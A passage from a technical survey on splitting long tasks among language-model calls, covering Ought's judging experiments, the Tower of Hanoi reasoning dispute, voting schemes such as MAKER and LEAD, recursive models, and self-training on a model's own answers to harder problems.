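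| What the judges evaluated | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims with quotations, step by step | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of about 51%, so the step-by-step method could tell some good arguments from bad ones. But these figures are optimistic, because Ought chose how to combine the judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row, to get the highest recall with a precision above 80%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so this choice made a large difference. With other settings, the step-by-step method's precision fell to 60% and its accuracy to as low as 55%.

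The comparison between the last two rows is the most relevant to iterated amplification, because only the last row involves splitting an argument into subclaims. Ought says the results do not show whether the two differ significantly.

To study the mistakes, Ought fixed one setting, under which the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of these, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could respond only with quotations, and so could not point out that the argument had skipped a step.

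Some quotations were misleading without the rest of the review. To support the claim that a film was about high-school activists, the expert quoted passages that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for this was too scattered across the review to fit into a short quotation.

The method also rejected 12 true claims. For half of these, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, which made it hard to build a convincing small argument. For example, one review described a series of unpleasant encounters in a way that made the film sound good, although no single sentence gave much evidence of its quality.

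Ought expects larger trees to help, because they could break complex steps into simpler ones. But every extra step is another chance to reject a valid argument. The arguments with subclaims averaged 4.2 steps. If the method accepted each valid step 85% of the time, independently, it would accept only about half of the valid arguments. With three subclaims under every claim, a tree of depth five has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. To accept half of the valid arguments of that size, the method would have to accept each valid step 99.4% of the time.

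The judges did only part of H's job. Like H, they combined pieces of evidence without knowing the context, but the experts who split up the claims had read the whole review. H has to choose the subquestions without that advantage. The judges' task was harder in one way, because about half of the arguments they saw were attempts to support something false. X learns to imitate the amplified answers and gets no reward for making false claims convincing.

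In September 2022, Ought released a Python library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model. In these programs, the model could do the small tasks that people had done in the earlier experiments.

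## Splitting long tasks among language model calls

Several groups have had language models split hard questions at test time, as Evans and colleagues suggested. They keep decomposition but drop distillation.

### GPT-3 and arithmetic

An early test came from EleutherAI, a research group, which used OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020. GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic, so there was a lot of room for splitting to help. In the first task it had to evaluate nested expressions, such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. After reading ten solved examples, it gave either the answer alone or a series of simpler expressions:

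(9 + −2 × 7) × 6 = (9 + −14) × 6 = −5 × 6 = −30.

The second task involved branching. EleutherAI defined a function h using two calls to g, and g using two calls to f, so finding h(1) takes two values of g and four of f. One prompt asked GPT-3 which function values it needed, and another gave it those values and asked for the result. GPT-3 therefore did both the splitting and the combining, which a hand-written program did in the amplification experiments. The table gives the accuracy on both tasks:

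| Depth | Nested, direct | Nested, in steps | Branching, direct | Branching, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.40% | 66.35% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.40% | 39.45% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.60% | 17.20% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

A longer text also gives a language model more computation, because the model does the same amount for every token. To separate the two effects, EleutherAI padded the direct questions with spaces until they were as long as the worked solutions. Accuracy at depth 1 fell slightly, to 13.90%, so the benefit came from the intermediate results, not the extra tokens.

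If every level of nesting had the same 66% chance of success, accuracy would be 44% at depth 2 and 29% at depth 3. The real scores are lower, so the steps must have become harder. GPT-3 had to copy the whole remaining expression at every step, and longer expressions gave it more opportunities to drop a bracket. At depth 3, 46% of its responses had the wrong number of steps or contained an expression that a program could not read.

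The branching scores may also be too low because of mistakes in the prompts. In one of the examples that EleutherAI prints, the prompt gives f(5) as 5, but the calculation then uses 44, the correct value. Other examples contain the same kind of mistake. If the experiment used these prompts, they taught GPT-3 to ignore some of the values it received.

Splitting didn't help with MathQA, a collection of word problems with five possible answers each. GPT-3 scored at most 22.5%, compared with 20% for guessing. EleutherAI suggests that the steps in the example solutions still left out too much, such as the formula connecting distance and speed.

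### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks.

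In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had to write the full list of moves without running any code, and a simulator checked every move. The researchers took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

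On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. Near that point, the models started writing shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models cannot reliably carry out exact procedures and do not develop general problem-solving skills.

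Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He objects, among other things, that long solutions run into output limits. At ten tokens per move, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. But accuracy collapsed with far fewer disks, so the limit can't explain the result. Lawsen argues that models also stop early to keep answers short, citing an output that breaks off "to avoid making this too long".

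His second complaint concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the test counted every answer at those sizes as a failure.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran only a few trials. They are good evidence that the models know the algorithm, but a model can know an algorithm without being able to carry it out for hundreds of steps. Shojaee and colleagues point out that models have probably seen such programs in training.

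Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi results for more than 12 disks and the River Crossing results for six or more pairs from a revised version of their paper. Most of the failures remained. Models mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the output limit, so early stopping cannot explain it.

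A steady rate of random mistakes doesn't explain these results well either. A model with an independent 1-in-40 chance of a mistake on each move would finish the 31 moves for five disks only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished them.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another explanation. They suggest that small errors in attention add up over a long text and produce a wrong token only when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy on a task of c steps has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go. For q = 2 it simplifies to

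accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²)).

With r set to 1/10,000 for illustration, this gives a much sharper drop than independent mistakes that lead to the same accuracy at 100 steps:

| Steps | Independent mistakes | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their Tower of Hanoi task, the models had to list the first c moves for ten disks. The prompt gave a simple rule for choosing which disk to move at move n, based on the position of the last 1 in the binary form of n. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The researchers also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution wouldn't work. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists, following the curve the formula predicted.

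An abrupt collapse can therefore happen without any change in how a model reasons. But other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, and the formula doesn't explain why models wrote less as the puzzles grew. The formula also did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all until the prompt forced the model to use a particular method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model otherwise switches methods as the numbers get longer.

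### A million moves without an error

If errors build up over a long text, giving each move its own call should prevent the build-up. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for 20 disks, which need 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Their system, MAKER, has three parts:

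- Each call makes one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the new position.
- The model answers each prompt several times, until one answer has three more votes than any other. A vote counts for an answer only if both the move and the new position match.
- The system discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again.

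The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Without voting, a model that gets 99% of moves right would have essentially no chance of getting all 1,048,575 right, since 0.99 to the power of 1,048,575 is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷. To see what voting adds, suppose each vote is independent and right with probability p, all wrong votes agree with one another, and voting stops when one side leads by k votes.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely, because it contains k more right votes than wrong ones. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, so the chance of choosing the right move is

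pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At 99% accuracy, the odds in favour of the right move are 99ᵏ to 1:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Wrong moves expected in a full run | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | about 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | about 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

A lead of three takes about 3.1 votes per move on average, and a lead of four takes about 4.1. Raising the chance of a flawless run from 34% to 99% therefore requires only a third more calls, or about 4.3 million instead of 3.2 million. A lead of three was enough for Meyerson and colleagues because GPT-4.1 mini made a mistake in only about one response in 1,000. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a flawless run.

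Voting works much less well on long answers. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy on each move, only about one response in 23,000 would be correct, and the system would need several correct responses to agree. Small steps make voting affordable. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that, with small steps, the total cost of the calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

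The errors were not completely independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole run. Both were wrong far more often when the system tried to repair badly formatted responses instead of discarding them. Discarding long or badly formatted responses removed some of these shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

### Moves that voting gets wrong

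Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose that on one move in a run of a million, the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. If voting stops when one answer leads by three votes, it picks the right move 23% of the time. Raising the required lead to ten reduces this to under 2%, so more voting makes the result worse, and an error on this one move can ruin the whole run.

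Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such moves in Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles. Red and blue checkers, n of each, start on opposite sides of an empty space. The solver has to swap the two colours by sliding a checker forward or jumping it over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution has (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé put the best strategy in the prompt and did not let the models use tools.

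On the Tower of Hanoi, voting should work well. OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move, for up to 12 disks. Even if it were wrong 8% of the time on every move, independent votes with a lead of five would complete all 4,095 moves about 98% of the time. On Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but a few were wrong more than half the time. The table gives the share of puzzles that GPT-5.2 solved at a low reasoning setting:

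| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour but never solved the one with 15. Success depends on whether the solution passes through a position that the model consistently gets wrong, not on the solution's length.

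The model usually chose the right move in these positions but wrote the new board incorrectly. It tended to add a checker to a long row of blue ones, while o4-mini tended to leave one out of a row of red ones. Pushkin and Abbé connect this with Zhou and colleagues' finding that transformers have difficulty copying strings with many repeated symbols. They suggest that numbering the checkers might help, since the numbered disks in the Tower of Hanoi cause fewer mistakes of this kind.

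Their own method, LEAD, gives up some of the isolation between calls. When votes on a move disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves, starting from the current position and again from the previous one. LEAD discards predictions that contradict the moves already made, then takes a vote among the rest. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when its prediction started at that position, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

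LEAD can still accept a wrong move if all the first votes agree on it. This happened so often with 17 checkers that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first votes to 70. LEAD also uses more tokens than ordinary voting. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

The models made mistakes on largely different moves, so a vote among several models might also remove many of the errors. All the models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may have fewer of these weak points.

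### What the million moves leave untested

Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into moves, so their result is about reliable execution, not whether a language model can find a good decomposition. They also describe a first attempt at having a model find one. Some calls to GPT-4.1 mini propose ways to divide a multiplication of large numbers, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the smallest parts. The researchers call the results promising but preliminary.

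No model learned anything from the million correct moves, so solving the puzzle again would take another three million calls. A distilled model could not list a million moves in one call, but it could identify which disk moves at step 500,000, because the binary rule doesn't require working through the earlier steps. It might learn that rule or a worse one, and its errors could no longer be corrected at each step.

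### Training models to call themselves

Other researchers train the model to split problems. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) gives an example for the Tower of Hanoi. The model receives an instruction, such as moving three disks from peg 1 to peg 3, and has to replace it with three smaller ones: move two disks to peg 2, move disk 3 to peg 3, and move the two disks from peg 2 to peg 3. A stack holds the remaining instructions, and the model receives only the current one.

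Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, turned this idea into a general design. Their model can write a call that contains a subproblem. The surrounding program then pauses the current text and starts a new one containing only the subproblem. When the model returns an answer, the program deletes the work on the subproblem and adds the answer to the paused text. The model can make further calls while working on a subproblem.

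They prove that this greatly reduces how much text the model must read at once. If the model can read an amount proportional to S, where S is at least the length of the input, recursion can solve any problem that a computer can solve in time exponential in S. A model that keeps all its work in one text would need to read exponentially more at once. Recursion does not shorten the computation, and it may repeat the same subproblem many times. The proof shows that suitable transformers exist, but not that training finds them.

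In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. Suppose the conditions are "x or y", "not x, or z" and "not x, or not z". The model first tries x = true in a call, which returns "No" because z would have to be both true and false. The model then tries x = false, which works if y is true, and answers "Yes".

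The trained model got 98% of easy instances right, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. It was trained only on easy and medium instances, so its score on the hard ones is some evidence that the procedure carries over to longer searches, though not reliably. Much larger models scored between 46% and 53% on the hard instances, but they had no training on the task.

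Their second experiment was a fairer comparison. Three small transformers of the same design learned from the same solver's records to decide which player can force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board. One wrote all its work in a single text, one used PENCIL, which erases finished work from a single text, and one used recursive calls:

| What the score counts | Single text | PENCIL | Recursive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
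| Right winner | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Right winner with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Whole search matches the solver's | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Same, on longer searches than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |

The three networks named the right winner almost equally often, but the stricter scores show that the network with a single text often did so without a valid search. Recursive calls helped most on long searches, though the network that used them still failed to reproduce more than 60% of them.

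Like the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, both experiments needed a solver that could write out the correct calls. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) instead recorded how a language model with 480 billion parameters split up long tasks, filtered the records, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate them. The training covered only the top-level call, because answering the smaller questions is ordinary work for a language model. In iterated amplification's terms, this trains H′ and leaves X unchanged. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) similarly trained models with 27 billion parameters on 2,479 dialogues. In each dialogue, a model solves one task in a chain, submits its answer to a check, and hands the next task to a copy of itself.

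A model cannot learn to split tasks by imitation if no one has good examples. A program may still check the final result, but there is no ground truth for the subtasks that the model invents. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, therefore train one model to split tasks, solve the parts and judge the solutions. For each subtask, the model writes criteria that a good answer should meet. Lyu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to training the model to write better criteria, which also made it better at solving the subtasks. Their method still relies on a final outcome that someone can verify.

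## Training on a model's own answers to harder problems

A model can also learn from its own answers to harder problems without splitting the problems up, if it already gets many of them right. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a small transformer on correctly labelled easy problems and had it answer slightly harder ones. They then trained it on those answers as if they were correct, and repeated the process.

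### One more digit each round

A program first generates a set D₀ of easy problems with their correct answers, and training on it produces the model M₀. In round r, the program generates problems x that are one step harder, and the latest model answers them. The new training set is

Dᵣ = {(x, Mᵣ₋₁(x))},

which pairs every problem with the model's answer instead of the correct one. Further training on D₀, D₁, …, Dᵣ together produces Mᵣ. Half of the training examples come from the newest set. The correct answers in D₀ stay in use throughout, to make it less likely that the model drifts away from them.

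The network is an ordinary transformer with six layers and 14 million weights, except that it has no positional encoding. One test was reverse addition, in which both numbers and their sum are written last digit first. The model started with 2 million labelled additions of numbers with 1 to 16 digits. Each round then added 50,000 examples that the model had labelled itself, with numbers one digit longer. It became nearly perfect on numbers of up to 100 digits. Going from 16 digits to 100 takes 84 rounds and 4.2 million self-labelled examples, about twice the number it started with.

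| Task | Labelled problems | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition | 1 to 16 digits | None | Nearly perfect up to 100 digits |
| Copying and reversing strings | 1 to 10 symbols | None | Perfect beyond 120 symbols |
| Addition in the usual order | 1 to 10 digits | Length | Above 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | Up to 5 by 5 digits | Length and vote | Nearly perfect up to 9 by 9 digits |
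| Shortest path in a maze | 1 to 9 steps | Vote | Continued success up to 30 steps |

By the time the model is tested on 100 digits, it has trained on inputs of about that length, so its score is not evidence of length generalization in the usual sense, though it never received correct answers for those inputs. Each round requires the model to generalize to inputs one digit longer, which is much easier than jumping from 16 digits to 100.

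Random additions rarely contain the long carries that the Neural GPU failed on, so Lee and colleagues built a test with at least 500 additions for every carry length. They tested models that had first trained on additions of 1 to 10 digits, then on their own answers to additions of up to 19 digits. In reverse addition, the model was nearly perfect even when a carry passed through 20 columns, while accuracy on these longest carries was 80% with digits in the usual order.

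### Filters that need no correct answers

Addition in the usual order is harder because the model has to write the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit. Without a filter, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds.

When problems are longer than those in training, the model often stops writing too early, and Lee and colleagues used this to find wrong answers. Their length filter compares every answer with the longest one in the same batch and discards those that are much shorter. The sum of two 30-digit numbers has 30 or 31 digits, so we can tell that a 27-digit answer is wrong without adding the numbers. With this filter, training stayed stable for 60 rounds, although the filter cannot catch wrong answers of the right length.

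Multiplication fails without a filter because the model makes too many mistakes as soon as it leaves its training range. Its answers should include all the intermediate products, but it often leaves one out. Lee and colleagues lengthened one factor at a time, because going straight from 5 by 5 digits to 6 by 6 gave poor results. Even so, accuracy on 6-by-6 multiplication was only 13.7% after seven rounds without filtering.

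For this task they added a vote among five models trained with different random seeds, and kept an answer only if at least four of the models gave it. After the initial training, the models averaged 31% accuracy on products of 5-digit and 6-digit numbers, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. Separately trained models often make different mistakes, so they seldom agree on a wrong answer.

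The vote also discards most of the problems. If each of five models is right on 31% of problems, an average of 1.55 models are right per problem, so four or more can be right on at most 39% of problems. Including the wrong answers that pass, the vote keeps at most 42%. The problems it keeps are probably easier than average, since the models agreed on them.

Combining the vote with the length filter worked best. A single model with five times as many self-labelled examples and no filter did worse than one with the original amount, so the improvement did not come from more data. The models also needed to stay different from one another, since they did worse on larger multiplications when all five trained on the same self-labelled set than when each made its own.

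The mazes have no loops, and the model has to list the nodes on the way from start to finish. In 30-node mazes, with paths that grew by one step per round, the model's labels got steadily worse without a filter. Keeping only the answers on which three models agreed prevented this. However, longer paths in these mazes have fewer wrong turns. A path of 9 steps leaves 20 of the 30 nodes on side branches, while a path of 29 steps uses every node, so the success on the longest paths is less impressive than it looks.

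In a second experiment, paths stayed at 9 steps and the mazes grew by three nodes per round, so there were more wrong turns to avoid. The vote worked again, and more than 99.7% of the labels it kept were right. Lee and colleagues also tried a program that checks whether every move follows a connection and whether the path ends in the right place. It did about as well as the vote, and checking the moves helped more than checking the end.

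### From a few wrong labels to a collapse

Wrong labels in one round make the next model less accurate, so that model produces more wrong labels. Lee and colleagues call this an *error avalanche*. For example, if one label in a thousand is wrong at first and that share grows by a tenth every round, it reaches 1% after about 24 rounds, 10% after about 48, and 100% by round 73. A small share of wrong labels can therefore go unnoticed for many rounds, and the 84 rounds of reverse addition are enough for it to grow large.

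To test how many errors the model tolerates, the researchers added wrong answers after rounds 5 and 20 of reverse addition and trained it for five more rounds. Some wrong answers were random numbers of the right length, and others imitated the model's typical mistakes, which are digits that are off by one and missing digits near the end. With enough wrong answers, accuracy on the next lengths fell sharply. The imitated mistakes did more damage than the random numbers, and the model tolerated more errors after round 20 than after round 5.

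In another run, the researchers replaced some of the labels for 19-digit additions with random numbers. The model still did well with 80% of them replaced. It did worse when it trained on its own answers with a similar share wrong. This fits the earlier argument about permutations, that a network can learn to ignore errors only if they follow no pattern. The model's own errors do follow patterns, so the share of wrong labels alone doesn't determine whether training will collapse.

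More self-labelled data can reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained ten models on additions of 1 to 10 digits and had each label between 10,000 and 1 million additions of 11 digits. For models that were less than 98% accurate at 11 digits, training on larger sets reduced accuracy at both 11 and 12 digits. All the runs used the same total number of 11-digit examples, counting repeats, so models trained on larger sets saw more varied mistakes and fewer repeated examples.

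The models also tended to memorize their mistakes. Accuracy on the 19-digit additions that a model had labelled wrongly fell in later rounds. The mistakes did not always spread to new problems, because a model can memorize a few wrong examples as exceptions and still learn the general rule.

### Larger steps and pretrained models

After more rounds, the models could solve problems further beyond their training range, so Lee and colleagues tried adding several lengths at once. This reduced the number of rounds needed for 10-by-10 multiplication from 41 to 19. But they added only sizes on which the model scored above 99%, and measuring that score requires the correct answers, so the faster schedule depends on ground truth even though the training labels don't. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a practical version would need a substitute for this check, perhaps how often separately trained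 models agree.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which problem length doubled at every stage and the model trained on its own answers to the new problems. Models normally generalize on this task only to a fixed multiple of their training length. After several stages, the model did as well at long lengths as models do on an easier kind of task. Doubling takes a model from 16 digits to more than 100 in three stages. Having so few stages gives errors fewer chances to build up, but the model has to generalize much further at each one.

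Lee and colleagues also tried reverse addition with pretrained language models from Meta's Llama family, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The larger one generalized further in each round, and both could handle larger increases in difficulty per round than the 14-million-parameter network. But their pretraining text may have included long additions, so their ability to add long numbers may not have come entirely from the easy examples and their own answers.

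### Slight generalization or decomposition

In iterated amplification, X's training answers are better than its own because a supervisor builds them from easier questions. In Lee and colleagues' method, the model's skill has to carry over to slightly harder problems, and filters then remove some of the mistakes. The two methods therefore need different things:

| | Training on own answers | Iterated amplification |
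|---|---|---|
| Correct information from outside | Labels for easy problems | Answers to primitive questions |
| Source of better training answers | Slight generalization, then filtering | A supervisor's decomposition |
| What people have to provide | Problems in small steps of difficulty | A correct way to split questions, and training questions that include the parts |
| What makes it fail | Large jumps in difficulty, or mistakes that the models share | Questions that nobody can split, or answers too complex for a single call |

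The question of which letter a scribble represents is hard to split into smaller questions, but a model that reads neat letters may be able to label slightly messier ones, and then messier ones still. People can split the design of a transit system into questions about routes and costs, but there is no obvious series of slightly harder transit systems that starts with ones a program can label. Lee and colleagues say that how to define difficulty for real tasks remains an open question. Even for multiplication, their method needed the intermediate steps, because a model that writes only the final product hardly generalizes to longer numbers.

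An earlier method is closer to amplification. Lee and colleagues describe 2023 work by Zhang and Parkes in which a model solved longer additions by writing out its reasoning and was then trained to give those answers directly. The model started from 6-digit examples and reached 24 digits. The training answers were better than the model's direct answers because it had used more computation to produce them.

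Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, compared decomposition with direct self-labelling. For addition, a fixed rule cuts the numbers into blocks, the model adds each pair of blocks, and the rule joins the results. To label 1133 + 2244, the model computes 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, and the rule joins these into 3377. The model then trains to give the whole answer at once. In a second task, finding a route through a grid, the rule joins routes through single rooms.

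Training on labels made this way let the models solve harder problems on both tasks, while training directly on their own answers gave little or no improvement. Each round added two digits for addition and one room for the grid. These steps were larger than Lee and colleagues', which may have put direct self-labelling at a disadvantage.

Shin and colleagues then looked for the limits of decomposition and found that the final accuracy depends heavily on accuracy on the parts. A model that solved 99.4% of single rooms ended with an average accuracy of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% ended at 19.4%. If errors are independent, a label made by joining the answers for 13 rooms is right 92% of the time for the first model and 5% for the second.

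The rule for joining answers can also be wrong. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, which the rule joins into 33105 instead of 3405 because it ignores the carry between blocks. Discarding such cases let the model improve again. It even learned to carry between blocks, probably because it had seen carries inside them.

In a third task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the rule compares only the runs in the two parts and gives four. Discarding the wrong labels made every remaining label correct, but it also removed every example with a run longer than those in its two parts, which kept the model from learning an important part of the task. When the run across the join was three symbols longer than any in the parts, accuracy was close to zero.

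### When an easy-to-hard curriculum helps

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for self-improvement with a *verifier*, a program that recognizes correct answers. In each round, the model answers a set of questions, the verifier discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. This prevents an error avalanche from starting in the same way, but the model can still get worse if it has too few correct answers to learn from.

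The theory makes three main assumptions:

- The verifier's decisions are always right.
- Training picks the best-fitting model from a finite set, and this set contains one that matches the pattern of the accepted answers exactly.
- Except on a small share γ of questions, the model's chance of answering correctly is at least a fixed fraction of its average accuracy. This rules out a model that answers half the questions perfectly and has almost no chance on the rest.

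If the model's accuracy is x, then with high probability its accuracy after the next round is at least

F(x) = 1 − γ − A/√(x − B),

where A and B are both proportional to 1/√n. A more accurate model gives more answers that pass the verifier, so it has more data to learn from and a higher guarantee for the next round.

We can see how this works by setting γ and B to zero. With A = 0.2, a model that starts at 30% is guaranteed at least 63% after one round, 75% after two and 77% after three, where the guarantee levels off. Four times as many questions cut A in half:

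| Questions per round | A | Starting accuracies from which the guarantee rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | None |
| 4,000 | 0.2 | 4% to 77% |
| 16,000 | 0.1 | 1% to 89% |

The numbers of questions are only illustrative. Outside these ranges the model may still improve, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. If the model is too weak, it produces too few correct answers to learn from. If it is already very good, the errors from training on a limited sample can outweigh the benefit.

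Liu and colleagues found both effects in experiments. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters fell from 3.0% to 2.7% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, but rose from 18.9% to 36.1% on an easier collection. The much stronger Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on the easier collection. The number of questions also mattered, as Qwen3-8B improved from 27.5% to 30.7% on GSM8K with 2,400 questions per round but fell to 23.5% with 600.

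The main theorem compares two ways of training over L rounds on questions with L levels of difficulty. A curriculum uses one level per round, from easiest to hardest, while a fixed mixture draws equally from all levels in every round. Both use the same number of questions, and the final test covers all levels equally. The theorem assumes that the levels have the same order of difficulty for every model that training might produce. It also requires the ratio of a model's accuracy on level i to its accuracy on level i + 1 to lie between (1 + 1/i)^β′ and (1 + 1/i)^β. With β′ = 0.25 and β = 0.29, for example, accuracy on level 1 must be 19% to 22% higher, in relative terms, than on level 2.

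The curriculum has the better guarantee if the starting model is accurate enough, each round has enough questions, and the levels differ in difficulty by a moderate, predictable amount. If the levels are almost equally hard, their order makes little difference. If they are far apart, a model that has just learned one level still gets few answers right on the next. As the number of questions falls towards a critical value, the range of starting accuracies for which the curriculum has the better guarantee shrinks sharply.

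These comparisons are between two lower bounds, so they don't prove that the curriculum produces a more accurate model. The experiments give some evidence that it does. When a language model had to find the length of the shortest path in a graph, the curriculum usually began to beat the mixture once each round had 2,000 to 3,000 questions.

For school mathematics, Liu and colleagues also tried schedules between the strict curriculum and the fixed mixture, which favour one level in each round but include the others. Such a schedule did best on nine of the ten kinds of problem they report. The strict curriculum did worse than the fixed mixture on four of the ten. They excluded kinds of problem on which the schedule made little difference, so these results probably overstate how much schedules matter in general.

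The need for a verifier limits where the theory applies. A program can check a path through a maze without having solved the maze. But if the answer is only the path's length, the program must be given the right answer or calculate it, so the training signal comes from the ground truth.

### Easy and hard questions in ordinary language

Researchers have asked whether training on easy questions also prepares language models for hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions after giving them easy examples, hard examples or none. If E, H and U are the three accuracies, the share of the benefit that easy examples provide is

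(E − U)/(H − U).

If training on easy examples raises accuracy from 50% to 58%, and training on hard ones raises it from 50% to 60%, the easy examples provide 80% of the benefit of the hard ones. In tests with science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, this share was usually between 70% and 100%. For college science questions, it fell from 74% to 57% when the easy examples came from third grade instead of eighth grade.

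Hase and colleagues concluded that supervising models on tasks that people can't label might be easier than previously thought. But as few as ten examples were enough, and the researchers suggest that the examples brought out knowledge the models already had from pretraining. Lee and colleagues' small network had no such knowledge, so its success on longer additions is better evidence that a model can learn to solve harder problems from easy labels.

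Later results are less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) divided each of six collections of questions into ten levels of difficulty and trained models on one level at a time. The benefit was largest on neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. When the gap was large, models sometimes did worse than without this training.

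The training method may account for part of the disagreement. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small graph problems improved results on larger ones with every method tested except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which is the method Kordi and colleagues used.

The studies also measured difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps, while Kordi and colleagues used the results of thousands of language models. The two kinds of measure agreed very little on most of the collections. A curriculum that follows school grades may therefore contain large jumps for a model even if every step seems small to a teacher.

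## Reinforcement learning on generated algorithmic tasks

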